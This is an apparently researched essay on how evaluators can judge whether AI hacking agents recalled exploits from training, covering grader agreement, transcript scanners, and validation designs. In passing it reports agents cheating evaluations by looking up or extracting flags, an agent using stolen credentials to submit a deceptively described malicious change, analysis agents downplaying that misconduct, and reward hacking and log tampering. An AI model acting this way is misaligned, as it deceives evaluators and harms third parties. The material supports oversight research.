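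The tree would work well for judging where an exploit came from. "Did the agent recall the exploit?" could become "Does the first payload contain a table name?" and "Had any earlier output contained that name?" Caldwell and Harley also found that weaker, cheaper models could judge runs by stronger ones, and they suggest that checking a penetration test may be easier than carrying one out. That is probably true for questions that can be answered from the transcript. It's less likely to be true for recognising a published exploit, because a small judge model may never have learned the exploit that a larger agent remembers.

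CTFJudge, the system from *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, works from summaries on both sides. It condenses an expert's write-up and the agent's run, compares them, and scores six qualities: understanding of the vulnerability, thoroughness of reconnaissance, exploitation method, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The overall score is a weighted average,

CCI = *w*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>6</sub>*F*<sub>6</sub>,

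where CCI stands for "CTF Competency Index" and the team gave all six scores equal weight. A single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the grading. The conference version of the paper reports no comparison with human graders, so its scores are hard to interpret beyond a rough ranking. They do contain information that the solve rate lacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 64% of the challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48%, yet Pro had the higher average index. Whether a human expert would also have preferred Pro's runs is unknown.

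### Tracing a claim to its source

Agreement depends heavily on what graders have to decide, and two studies of other kinds of transcript illustrate the range.

Agreement was at the high end in *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where three people scored 50 turns from agents' runs on professional and everyday tasks, such as reconciling accounts or planning trips. They rated how well each turn served the goal, avoided waste, used the available information and checked its results. Every task had its own rubric with examples of what earned each score, and the annotators first practised together on five other turns. Kappa among the annotators was 0.874. A model grader, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 0.851 against their averaged scores.

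The paper's main text attributes the 0.874 to the experts who wrote the first rubrics, while an appendix attributes it to the three annotators. Wu and colleagues also don't explain how they turned averaged scores back into the categories that kappa requires, or whether near misses earned partial credit, which would raise kappa. Still, 87% of the disagreements between the model and the people were within one step on the scale, so the rubric seems to have prevented most large differences in scoring.

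In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two models half of a puzzle and let them talk. Four experts then read 100 of the dialogues without knowing which models produced them, how they scored or what an automated judge had decided.

| Question about the dialogue | Agreement among the experts (Fleiss' kappa) | Automated judge against the expert majority (Cohen's kappa) |
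|---|---|---|
| Can every claim be traced to information that one of the agents stated? | 0.398 | 0.707 |
| Did an agent ask its partner for a specific fact? | 0.650 | 0.668 |
| Did the agents combine their information before the decisive claim? | 0.694 | 0.725 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer before accepting it? | 0.567 | 0.508 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of the measure for more than two graders. The experts agreed least about sources, where no pair scored above 0.494. Sun and colleagues explain that finding every fabricated value in a long chain of deductions depends on how strict the reader is.

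This is the closest published result to the problem of exploit origin. As with the puzzle dialogues, a reader who suspects recall has to check whether each detail came from something earlier in the record, and decide whether it follows from the evidence or the agent must have known it already. Hacking transcripts are easier to check in one way, because table names and memory offsets are exact strings that a program can search for. They are harder in another, because nobody has a complete list of what the model saw in training, whereas the reader of a puzzle dialogue has both halves of the puzzle. Graders would probably need a very concrete rubric to reach a kappa of 0.87 on exploit origin.

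The automated judge agreed more closely with the experts' majority vote on sources than the experts agreed with one another. That doesn't mean it is better than an expert, because a majority vote is less affected by any one expert's mistakes. A fair comparison would test each expert against the majority of the other three.

### Building a scanner for recall

Dubois and colleagues' guide explains how to build and test scanners, automated detectors that search transcripts using either a fixed rule or a language model with a rubric. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the agency built its own scanners. Their advice overlaps, but this isn't independent confirmation, because CAISI contributed several of its practices to the guide (CAISI, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*). Neither source focuses on recall, so the following steps adapt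 their advice.

1. Read some runs by hand, including successful runs with suspiciously few steps. Then replace "Did the model remember this?" with a question that the record can answer, such as "Did the agent use a detail of the target before any instruction or output supplied it?"
2. Start with a scanner that flags too much. CAISI asked its first reviewer models to flag any internet search, or any success that differed from the expected solution, and tightened the rules after people had read the results. A first scanner for recall could flag every payload with a name that no earlier output contains.
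3. Give the scanner what a human expert would want, including the result of the run, the intended solution and any public exploits. CAISI's reviewer models struggled to tell whether an agent had succeeded. On CTFs, they also mistook legitimate solutions for unintended ones until CAISI added write-ups and solution files.
4. Define each label with examples that qualify and examples that don't. A correct guess of "users" as a table name belongs among the latter. Include "unknown", and an "other" label for cases that the rubric didn't foresee.
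5. Make the scanner explain its decision before giving a label, and cite the messages it relied on. Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners sometimes claim to have found content that clearly isn't there. A person can check a message number in seconds.
6. Run several different models and read the cases on which they disagree, because these often reveal an unclear rule.
7. Have people label a sample without seeing the scanner's answers or knowing what result the researchers expect. Show them the runs in random order, and include runs that the scanner didn't flag.

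The last step is the easiest to get wrong when recall is rare. If people check only the 60 flags that the imagined grader labelled "recalled", they will see that most of those labels are wrong, but they won't learn how many recalled flags the grader missed. If they also check 100 of the other 996 and find no recall, the true rate in that group could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 flags, which is more than three times the number of recalled flags in the whole set. It's better to sample heavily where recall is plausible, for instance among runs that the grader didn't label "recalled" but in which the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning.

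A sample chosen this way contains a larger share of recalled runs than the full set of flags, which inflates the scanner's F1 score. On a validation set with 100 recalled and 100 other flags, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have an F1 of 0.92. With the same error rates, its F1 on the full 1,056 flags would be 0.23. Evaluators who oversample rare cases should weight the results back to the original mix before reporting precision or F1.

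### Why a refusal is easier to find

Dubois and colleagues built a scanner for refusals in CTF runs. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals phrased in other words, so they switched to a language model that assigned one of four labels, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 samples, the model had an F1 score of 0.998 at detecting refusals and chose the correct label 99% of the time.

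The score is impressive, but it comes from a favourable case. One researcher labelled the whole validation set because the team considered refusal relatively objective, so there is no figure for human agreement. The guide also names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4. After reviewing the results, the team widened its definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, then compared the revised scanner with the same validation set. A new set would have been a better test, because a rule written to fix particular errors will usually score better on the transcripts where those errors occurred.

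Refusals are easy to identify mainly because a reader can point to the message where the agent declines or stops working. *MALT*, a dataset from METR (a research organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do on their own), covers natural and prompted behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations. Dubois and colleagues cite it for the observation that scanners show more promise at detecting explicit signs of reward hacking than subtle ones.

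Recall can leave both obvious and subtle signs in a transcript. A scanner should do well when an agent names a write-up and then submits the flag from it. A correct payload that appears before the agent has done the work to derive it is a subtler sign, because each message looks normal and only the earlier steps are missing. If an evaluator validates a scanner on obvious signs and then uses it to count subtle ones, the high validation score won't apply to that count. It would be safer to report sensitivity separately for runs in which the agent mentions its source and runs in which it doesn't.

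### Long transcripts and arbitrary choices

Dubois and colleagues advise splitting long transcripts into smaller pieces, because language models are worse at finding things in the middle of a long text. Splitting works for detecting refusals, but it can make a scanner report recall where there was none, because the piece that contains the payload may not contain the file listing from 300 steps earlier that supplied the table name. One solution is to have a model pick out the specific details in the payload and a program search the whole transcript for the first appearance of each. The program must also decode encoded text, or it will miss some of the sources.

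The problem grows when agents delegate. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that places an agent's actions, its sub-agents and model-generated labels on one timeline, with links back to the original messages. The paper demonstrates the tool on an AI research task that produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents. The main agent's context was compacted eight times during the task. In a hacking run with similar delegation and compaction, the source of a detail could be in a sub-agent's record, or in material that the main agent no longer had in full.

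Pilditch and colleagues also warn that evaluators who use model judges make many choices that could have been different, such as which judge to use, how to word the rubric, and whether to label single tool calls or whole chains of actions. Someone who tries several combinations and reports only one can unintentionally produce almost any conclusion. Their tool records the settings and helps users test whether labels change when they rename the categories but keep the definitions. For exploit origin, an evaluator could rename "recalled" to "type 2", and if many labels changed, the category name would be influencing the judge's labels.

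They also say that stable answers from one model and agreement between several help to assess reliability but don't establish validity. Establishing validity, they say, requires comparing the answers with the truth, which usually means an expert's validated judgement. But even an expert can only infer whether an agent recalled an exploit.

### Graders related to the agent

Model graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, according to research that Dubois and colleagues cite, and they can also prefer longer answers. The effect varies between datasets, so Dubois and colleagues recommend measuring it in one's own data. Related graders also tend to agree more with each other. When Wu and colleagues had four models score the same runs, the average correlation between two graders was 0.81, but 0.87 between the two Gemini models. A second grader from the same developer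 therefore provides a less independent check than one from a different developer.

CTFJudge shows how hard it is to spot such a bias afterwards. Its Claude judge scored Claude 4 Sonnet highest, but that model also solved the most challenges (76%), so the ranking could be fair.

A related grader may also be weak at spotting recall because it learned from the same write-ups as the agent. If a table name is familiar to both, the grader may treat it as something anyone would try and fail to check where the agent got it. Shared knowledge could also help the grader recognise the published exploit. Tests would be needed to show which effect is larger.

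An evaluator can look for a problem by having two judges label runs by models from both of their developers. These shares are invented.

| | Runs by developer A's model labelled "recalled" | Runs by developer B's model labelled "recalled" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from developer A | 10% | 20% |
| Judge from developer B | 18% | 16% |

Each judge finds less recall than the other does in the model from its own developer. This suggests bias rather than a difference in strictness, because a stricter judge would give more "recalled" labels to both models. Human labels would be needed to show which judge is biased, or whether both are.

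### Readers who know the solution

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias is a particular risk in grading exploits, because the experts best able to read a transcript have often already read a write-up of the exploit.

A reader's prior knowledge could push the label in either direction. In the Larder task, a reader who knows where the notes are will find it natural that the agent opened the right file first, and may not ask why it skipped a dozen others. That reader is likely to label a recalled step "constructed". Another reader, who has just studied the published exploit, sees the same five columns in the agent's payload and suspects copying, even though the site's query would have forced anyone to use five.

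Knowing the result of the run may have a similar effect. CTFJudge gave successful runs higher marks for exploitation method, efficiency and adaptability, but the record showed its judge whether the attack had worked. Successful agents probably are better in these respects. But a judge may also rate an odd choice as adaptable because the record shows that it worked, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

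CAISI's experience suggests that giving reviewers the solution helps, but its reviewers were looking for unintended solutions, which are hard to recognise without knowing the intended one. Readers judging whether an exploit was recalled or worked out during the task could work in two passes. In the first, without the write-up, they would list the details in the payload and record which ones the earlier outputs support. They would then lock those answers, open the write-up and look for matches. If many labels change in the second pass, the evaluator should find out whether the readers saw new evidence or only became more confident. Giving the write-up to a random half of the readers from the start would directly measure how it affects their labels.

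### When agents do the reading

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigation took place in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym tasks had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At DeepRed's later pace of just under an hour per transcript, for runs that stopped after 60 steps, one person would need up to seven months of full-time work to read that many. Three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, and they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents of their own.

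The analysis agents made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Spot checks were difficult because short excerpts made little sense without a lot of context and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR expects that other errors remain. It believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

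More subtly, the readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, with an innocuous description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no specific evidence that either analysis agent had misled it on purpose, but it couldn't rule this out, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack.

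A grader that trusts the agent's own account would be poor at judging whether an exploit was recalled. If the agent wrote that it had worked out a table name from the source code, the grader might repeat the claim without looking for the name in the code.

METR's researchers merged messages about tricking the automatic scorer and messages about tampering with logs into one category because their classifier was especially bad at telling them apart. An evaluator whose scanner can't separate recalled exploits from adapted ones could similarly report a single figure for runs that began with a remembered exploit.

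Evaluators can more safely delegate subtasks whose answers they can check. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed them and tested the method on 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times. Similarly, an evaluator can ask an analysis agent which message first mentions a table name, then confirm the answer with a text search.

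## Checking the labels on tasks whose solutions the model could not have seen

Graders who agree may all be relying on the same misleading cue, so recall labels need an independent check on tasks where the evaluator knows or has controlled whether the model saw a solution. Milner and colleagues had no such tasks, because their benchmarks were all public and they couldn't know what the models had seen in training. The audit in *CyberEvolver* had none either.

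| Check | Prediction if the labels are right | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks published after the model's knowledge cutoff | Graders find almost no recall of flags or complete exploits. | Several teams have compared success rates, but apparently not recall labels. |
| Altered copies of known tasks | A remembered payload fails, or the agent has to repair it. | Teams have changed names, descriptions and code layout, but mostly not the details an exploit needs. |
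| Planted exposure, in which researchers train a model on selected solutions | Graders find recall on the selected tasks and not on the others. | One team has done this with mathematics and science questions. For hacking it is only a proposal. |

The first prediction doesn't cover technique-level recall. A model can use SQL injection on a site written yesterday, so old techniques will still appear in new tasks.

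### Live competitions

A competition in progress is a good source of new tasks because its write-ups don't exist yet. *CTFusion* entered agents in five live CTFs in 2025, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much weaker than current models. Each model ran in two agent frameworks. A proxy presented all the agents as one team and forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge, to avoid distorting the scoreboard. Each agent saw only its own progress.

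With three attempts per challenge, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges on average. They solved 14.4% of 180 reused NYU-CTF challenges, which date from 2017 to 2023. If memory explained the whole gap, about 56% of the successes on the reused challenges would depend on it. But the live challenges may have been harder. The team found that the two sets had broadly similar difficulty weights on CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, but each weight applies to a whole event rather than a single challenge. The team calls its analysis suggestive, which seems right. Even if the 56% were correct, a grader couldn't use it to identify which successful runs involved recall.

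The team also told agents on the reused challenges not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, and the team attributes much of the original success to remembered or reconstructed solutions. The drop is weak evidence for this because it could easily be chance: a simple test that treats the two sets of runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.10. The instruction may also have discouraged agents from using ordinary security knowledge.

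Giving one of the frameworks web search had a much larger effect, raising its success rate on the reused challenges from 12.59% to 24.07%. The team found 71 cheating attempts in the logs. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other 8. One agent installed the benchmark's own Python package and printed the flag from it. The percentages fit 68 and 130 successes out of 540, a gain of 62, so lookup could account for the entire increase. However, the team doesn't report how many of the 71 attempts turned a failure into a success. Since the logs include the commands, an evaluator could use these runs as known positives for a "looked-up" label, but the runs can't validate a recall label.

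### Flaws disclosed before and after the cutoff

Real flaws have disclosure dates, so an evaluator can compare a model's results on tasks built from flaws disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. Shi and colleagues did this for CyberGym-E2E, which asks agents to find, trigger and patch flaws in open-source projects. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws from Google's kernelCTF programme and asked for programs that would crash the unpatched kernel, which is a step short of a full exploit. Both teams used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a difference at least as extreme as the one observed would occur by chance if the date had no effect.

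| Study | Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% | 1.00 |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% | 0.89 |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0.19 |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 58.6% | 52.4% | 0.55 |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex | 48.3% | 45.2% | 0.84 |

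Shi and colleagues also ran a Z-test, a similar comparison of two percentages, and got p-values of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.16. They correctly conclude that performance before and after the cutoff is statistically indistinguishable, but this doesn't mean that memory had no effect. They don't give the group sizes, but their percentages and p-values fit about 69 post-cutoff flaws for Opus 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.2. With groups that small, the GPT-5.2 result is compatible with either no drop or a true drop of up to 19 percentage points.

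CyberGym-E2E may also understate any effect of memory, because these success rates include cases where an agent found and patched any flaw in the project. In the main results with the $10 limit, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.2% of tasks, but its patch stopped the recorded flaw on only 7.6%. It apparently found a different flaw in most of its successes, so the recorded flaw's disclosure date had little to do with whether the model could have remembered the solution.

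Pu and colleagues had 58 flaws from before the cutoff and 42 from after it, and they checked whether one group was obviously harder. Race conditions, which depend on the timing of events and proved much harder to reproduce, made up 24.1% of the earlier flaws and 23.8% of the later ones. The two groups also had a similar mix of the main types of memory error. These similarities make the comparison better than one between old and live CTFs, but the stronger model's result is still compatible with a drop of up to 26 points.

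Their data also allow a rough test of whether a correct first attempt is a sign of recall. Across both models, the first program the agent compiled and uploaded worked in 10 of the 62 successes on earlier flaws (16%) and in 6 of the 41 on later flaws (15%). If recall caused most immediate successes, the share should be much lower after the cutoff. The counts are small, and the two models attempted the same flaws, so the test could miss a modest effect. Still, a grader who labelled all 16 runs "recalled" would very probably be wrong about the 6 on later flaws.

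The dates used in such comparisons are less exact than they appear. Pu and colleagues dated each flaw by when its patch was submitted, but kernelCTF releases write-ups and exploits later, so the model may have seen a patch but no exploit for some of the "earlier" flaws. When a model's cutoff is given only as a month, *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) excludes flaws published in that month. It had only three distinct flaws from after the models' cutoffs, too few for a useful comparison. The developer of GLM-5.2 publishes no cutoff, so *MobileCybench* (2026) uses the date of the runs, July 2026, as an upper limit. This is a safe choice, but it means an evaluator cannot call any flaw already public by then new to the model.

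An evaluator could separate memory from difficulty by testing models with different cutoffs on the same flaws. Shi and colleagues give cutoffs of May 2025 for Opus 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Flaws disclosed between those dates are new only to Opus 4.5. If GPT-5.2's advantage were larger on these flaws than on those from before May or after August, memory would be a likely explanation. This proposed test would need many more flaws than either study had.

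### Copies that break a remembered payload

An altered copy of a known task avoids most of the difficulty problem, because the evaluator can compare the copy with its original. *Capture the Flags*, the paper that introduced the tool Evolve-CTF, tests agents this way. The team took 16 Python challenges, 2 from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF, and produced 24 versions of each, including the original. It ran each of 13 model configurations five times on every version, for 24,960 runs in total. Evolve-CTF can rename everything in the code, insert useless loops, conditions, functions or comments, and pass the result to a second program that encrypts text and compresses the code.

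The models solved 98.0% of the originals and 97.3% of the renamed versions. The rate fell to 64.0% when the tool combined all four kinds of insertion, and to 28.4% when it used only the encryption and compression program. But 97.9% of the failures occurred because the agent ran out of tokens, so the drops mostly reflect extra work and don't show that the models had been relying on memory. Because the tool preserves what the code does, a remembered method would still work on every version.

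Benkraouda and colleagues renamed and reworded challenges that each model had already solved. On NYU-CTF, GPT-5 failed 30% of these after renaming and 25% after rewording, while Opus 4.7 failed 7.7% in both cases. On picoCTF, no model failed more than about 5%. When given only the descriptions, Opus 4.7 recited 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, but no model recited a complete NYU-CTF flag. If remembered flags caused the failures, one would expect more failures on picoCTF than on NYU-CTF.

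The starting success rate was 100% only because the team chose challenges that the model had solved in a single attempt. The model would probably have failed some of them on a second attempt even without the changes. When Pu and colleagues repeated their kernel experiment under identical settings, the stronger model failed on 11 (20%) of the 56 flaws it had reproduced the first time. A study of altered copies therefore also needs to rerun the originals.

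*AgentXploit* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, removes comments, names and original file paths from vulnerable code but keeps the flaw. The paper acknowledges that memorised patterns may still contribute. A stronger test would change details that the published exploit depends on while keeping the task equally difficult. For example, it could rename the table of administrator notes in Larder, the invented recipe site.

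This test can identify recall in a single run, which a comparison of success rates can't do. If the agent asks for the old table name, which no longer appears anywhere in the task, the name almost certainly came from memory. A grader who labelled that run "constructed" would be wrong. A run without old details is less informative, because the agent may have remembered the exploit but checked the source code before sending it. ExploitBench's randomised scoring works on a similar principle, though it breaks only payloads with fixed addresses.

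### Planting exposure on purpose

Deliberately training a model on the solutions to some tasks creates a set it is known to have seen, which the other checks mostly lack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team behind ExploitGym) did this with mathematics and science questions in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They trained open models on a random half of the questions in six benchmarks, with answers written by a stronger model, and kept the other half for comparison. They then tested ten methods for detecting which questions a model had seen.

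Several detection methods worked at first, and the best had an average AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. But after further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, every method became less accurate, although the models kept most of the benefit of having seen the questions. In another experiment, the team took models that could already reason and, as the last step of training, trained them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Almost every detection method then performed close to chance.

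These methods mostly use statistics of the model's output, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, so the results don't carry over directly to people reading transcripts. But they are a good reason not to validate a recall label only on a model that has just been trained on write-ups, because its recall might be much more obvious than that of a commercial model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning after such training.

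The training is feasible, as Zhuo and colleagues showed when they trained open models on thousands of invented hacking transcripts. Choosing the tasks is harder, because a model may have seen write-ups of old challenges before the experiment begins, and then the comparison half would not be unseen. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) adds that agents trained and tested on challenges from overlapping competitions may improve only because the format is familiar, and it calls for standard ways to separate training and test challenges. New private challenges would solve the problem of earlier exposure, but writing them takes work. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, produced 17 for a live university event with a security firm's support.

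Seeing a solution also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, supplying a public exploit in the prompt raised successes from 37 to 113 out of 495 attempts, so most still failed. An agent that has seen a solution may also succeed by working out its own attack. A validation study therefore needs separate evidence that the agent used the planted solution.

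### A small validation study

The design below is a proposal, and its figures for expected results are assumptions. It relies on a tracer, a meaningless word that the researchers place in each published payload, such as "marmalade" in the Larder exploit.

1. Write 80 private challenges that an open model can solve in about half its runs. For each, write a solution whose payload contains a different tracer, chosen at random.
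2. Make two copies of the model. Train copy A on the write-ups for 40 of the challenges and copy B on the write-ups for the other 40. Then give both copies the same reinforcement learning on unrelated hacking tasks.
3. Run each copy three times on all 80 challenges without internet access, for 480 runs in total.
4. Count a successful run as known recall if the model had trained on that write-up and its payload contains the tracer. Count every success on an unseen write-up as free of exploit recall. Set aside the exposed runs without a tracer, because their origin is uncertain.
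5. Replace the tracers throughout the transcripts with ordinary filler words, and make similar replacements in the other runs so that the editing isn't a clue.
6. Choose 60 runs from each group, with no more than one per challenge in a group. Mix them and have graders label them without knowing which model produced them.

Each challenge is exposed for one copy of the model and unseen for the other, so differences in difficulty should largely balance out. If the model solves half its runs, about 70 of the 80 challenges should produce at least one success without exposure. Nobody knows how often an exposed model would keep the tracer, so the researchers should measure this in a pilot and write more challenges if they expect fewer than 60 known cases of recall.

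The labels pass if the graders recognise at least 51 of the 60 recalled exploits and find recall in no more than 3 of the other 60 runs. A label of "recalled" or "adapted" counts as finding recall, but "unknown" doesn't. The researchers should set these thresholds before anyone grades a transcript. Meeting both thresholds exactly would give a sensitivity of 85% (95% interval 74% to 92%) and a specificity of 95% (95% interval 86% to 98%).

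If the chance of recall was 20% before grading, a recall label from such graders would raise it to 81%, or to 57% if both true rates were at the bottom of their intervals. That is accurate enough to select runs for closer study, but not to count something as rare as the recalled flags in Milner and colleagues' runs. If the graders fall short of these marks but have a high Cohen's kappa, they are probably relying on the same misleading cue.

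The sensitivity estimate will probably be too high for subtler cases, since a model that keeps a meaningless word has copied the payload fairly closely. To test some of these cases, the researchers could run the exposed copies on 30 altered challenges and see whether graders recognise a remembered exploit after the agent has repaired it. Thirty challenges are too few for a strict pass mark.

Evaluators can't usually train a commercial model on chosen write-ups, but they can check whether the false-positive rate is similar. They could have the same graders label 100 successful runs that the model completed without internet access, each on a different task published after its release. If the graders' specificity is 95%, they should wrongly label about five runs as exploit recall. They would do so for ten or more only about 3% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the labels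 are less reliable for that model.
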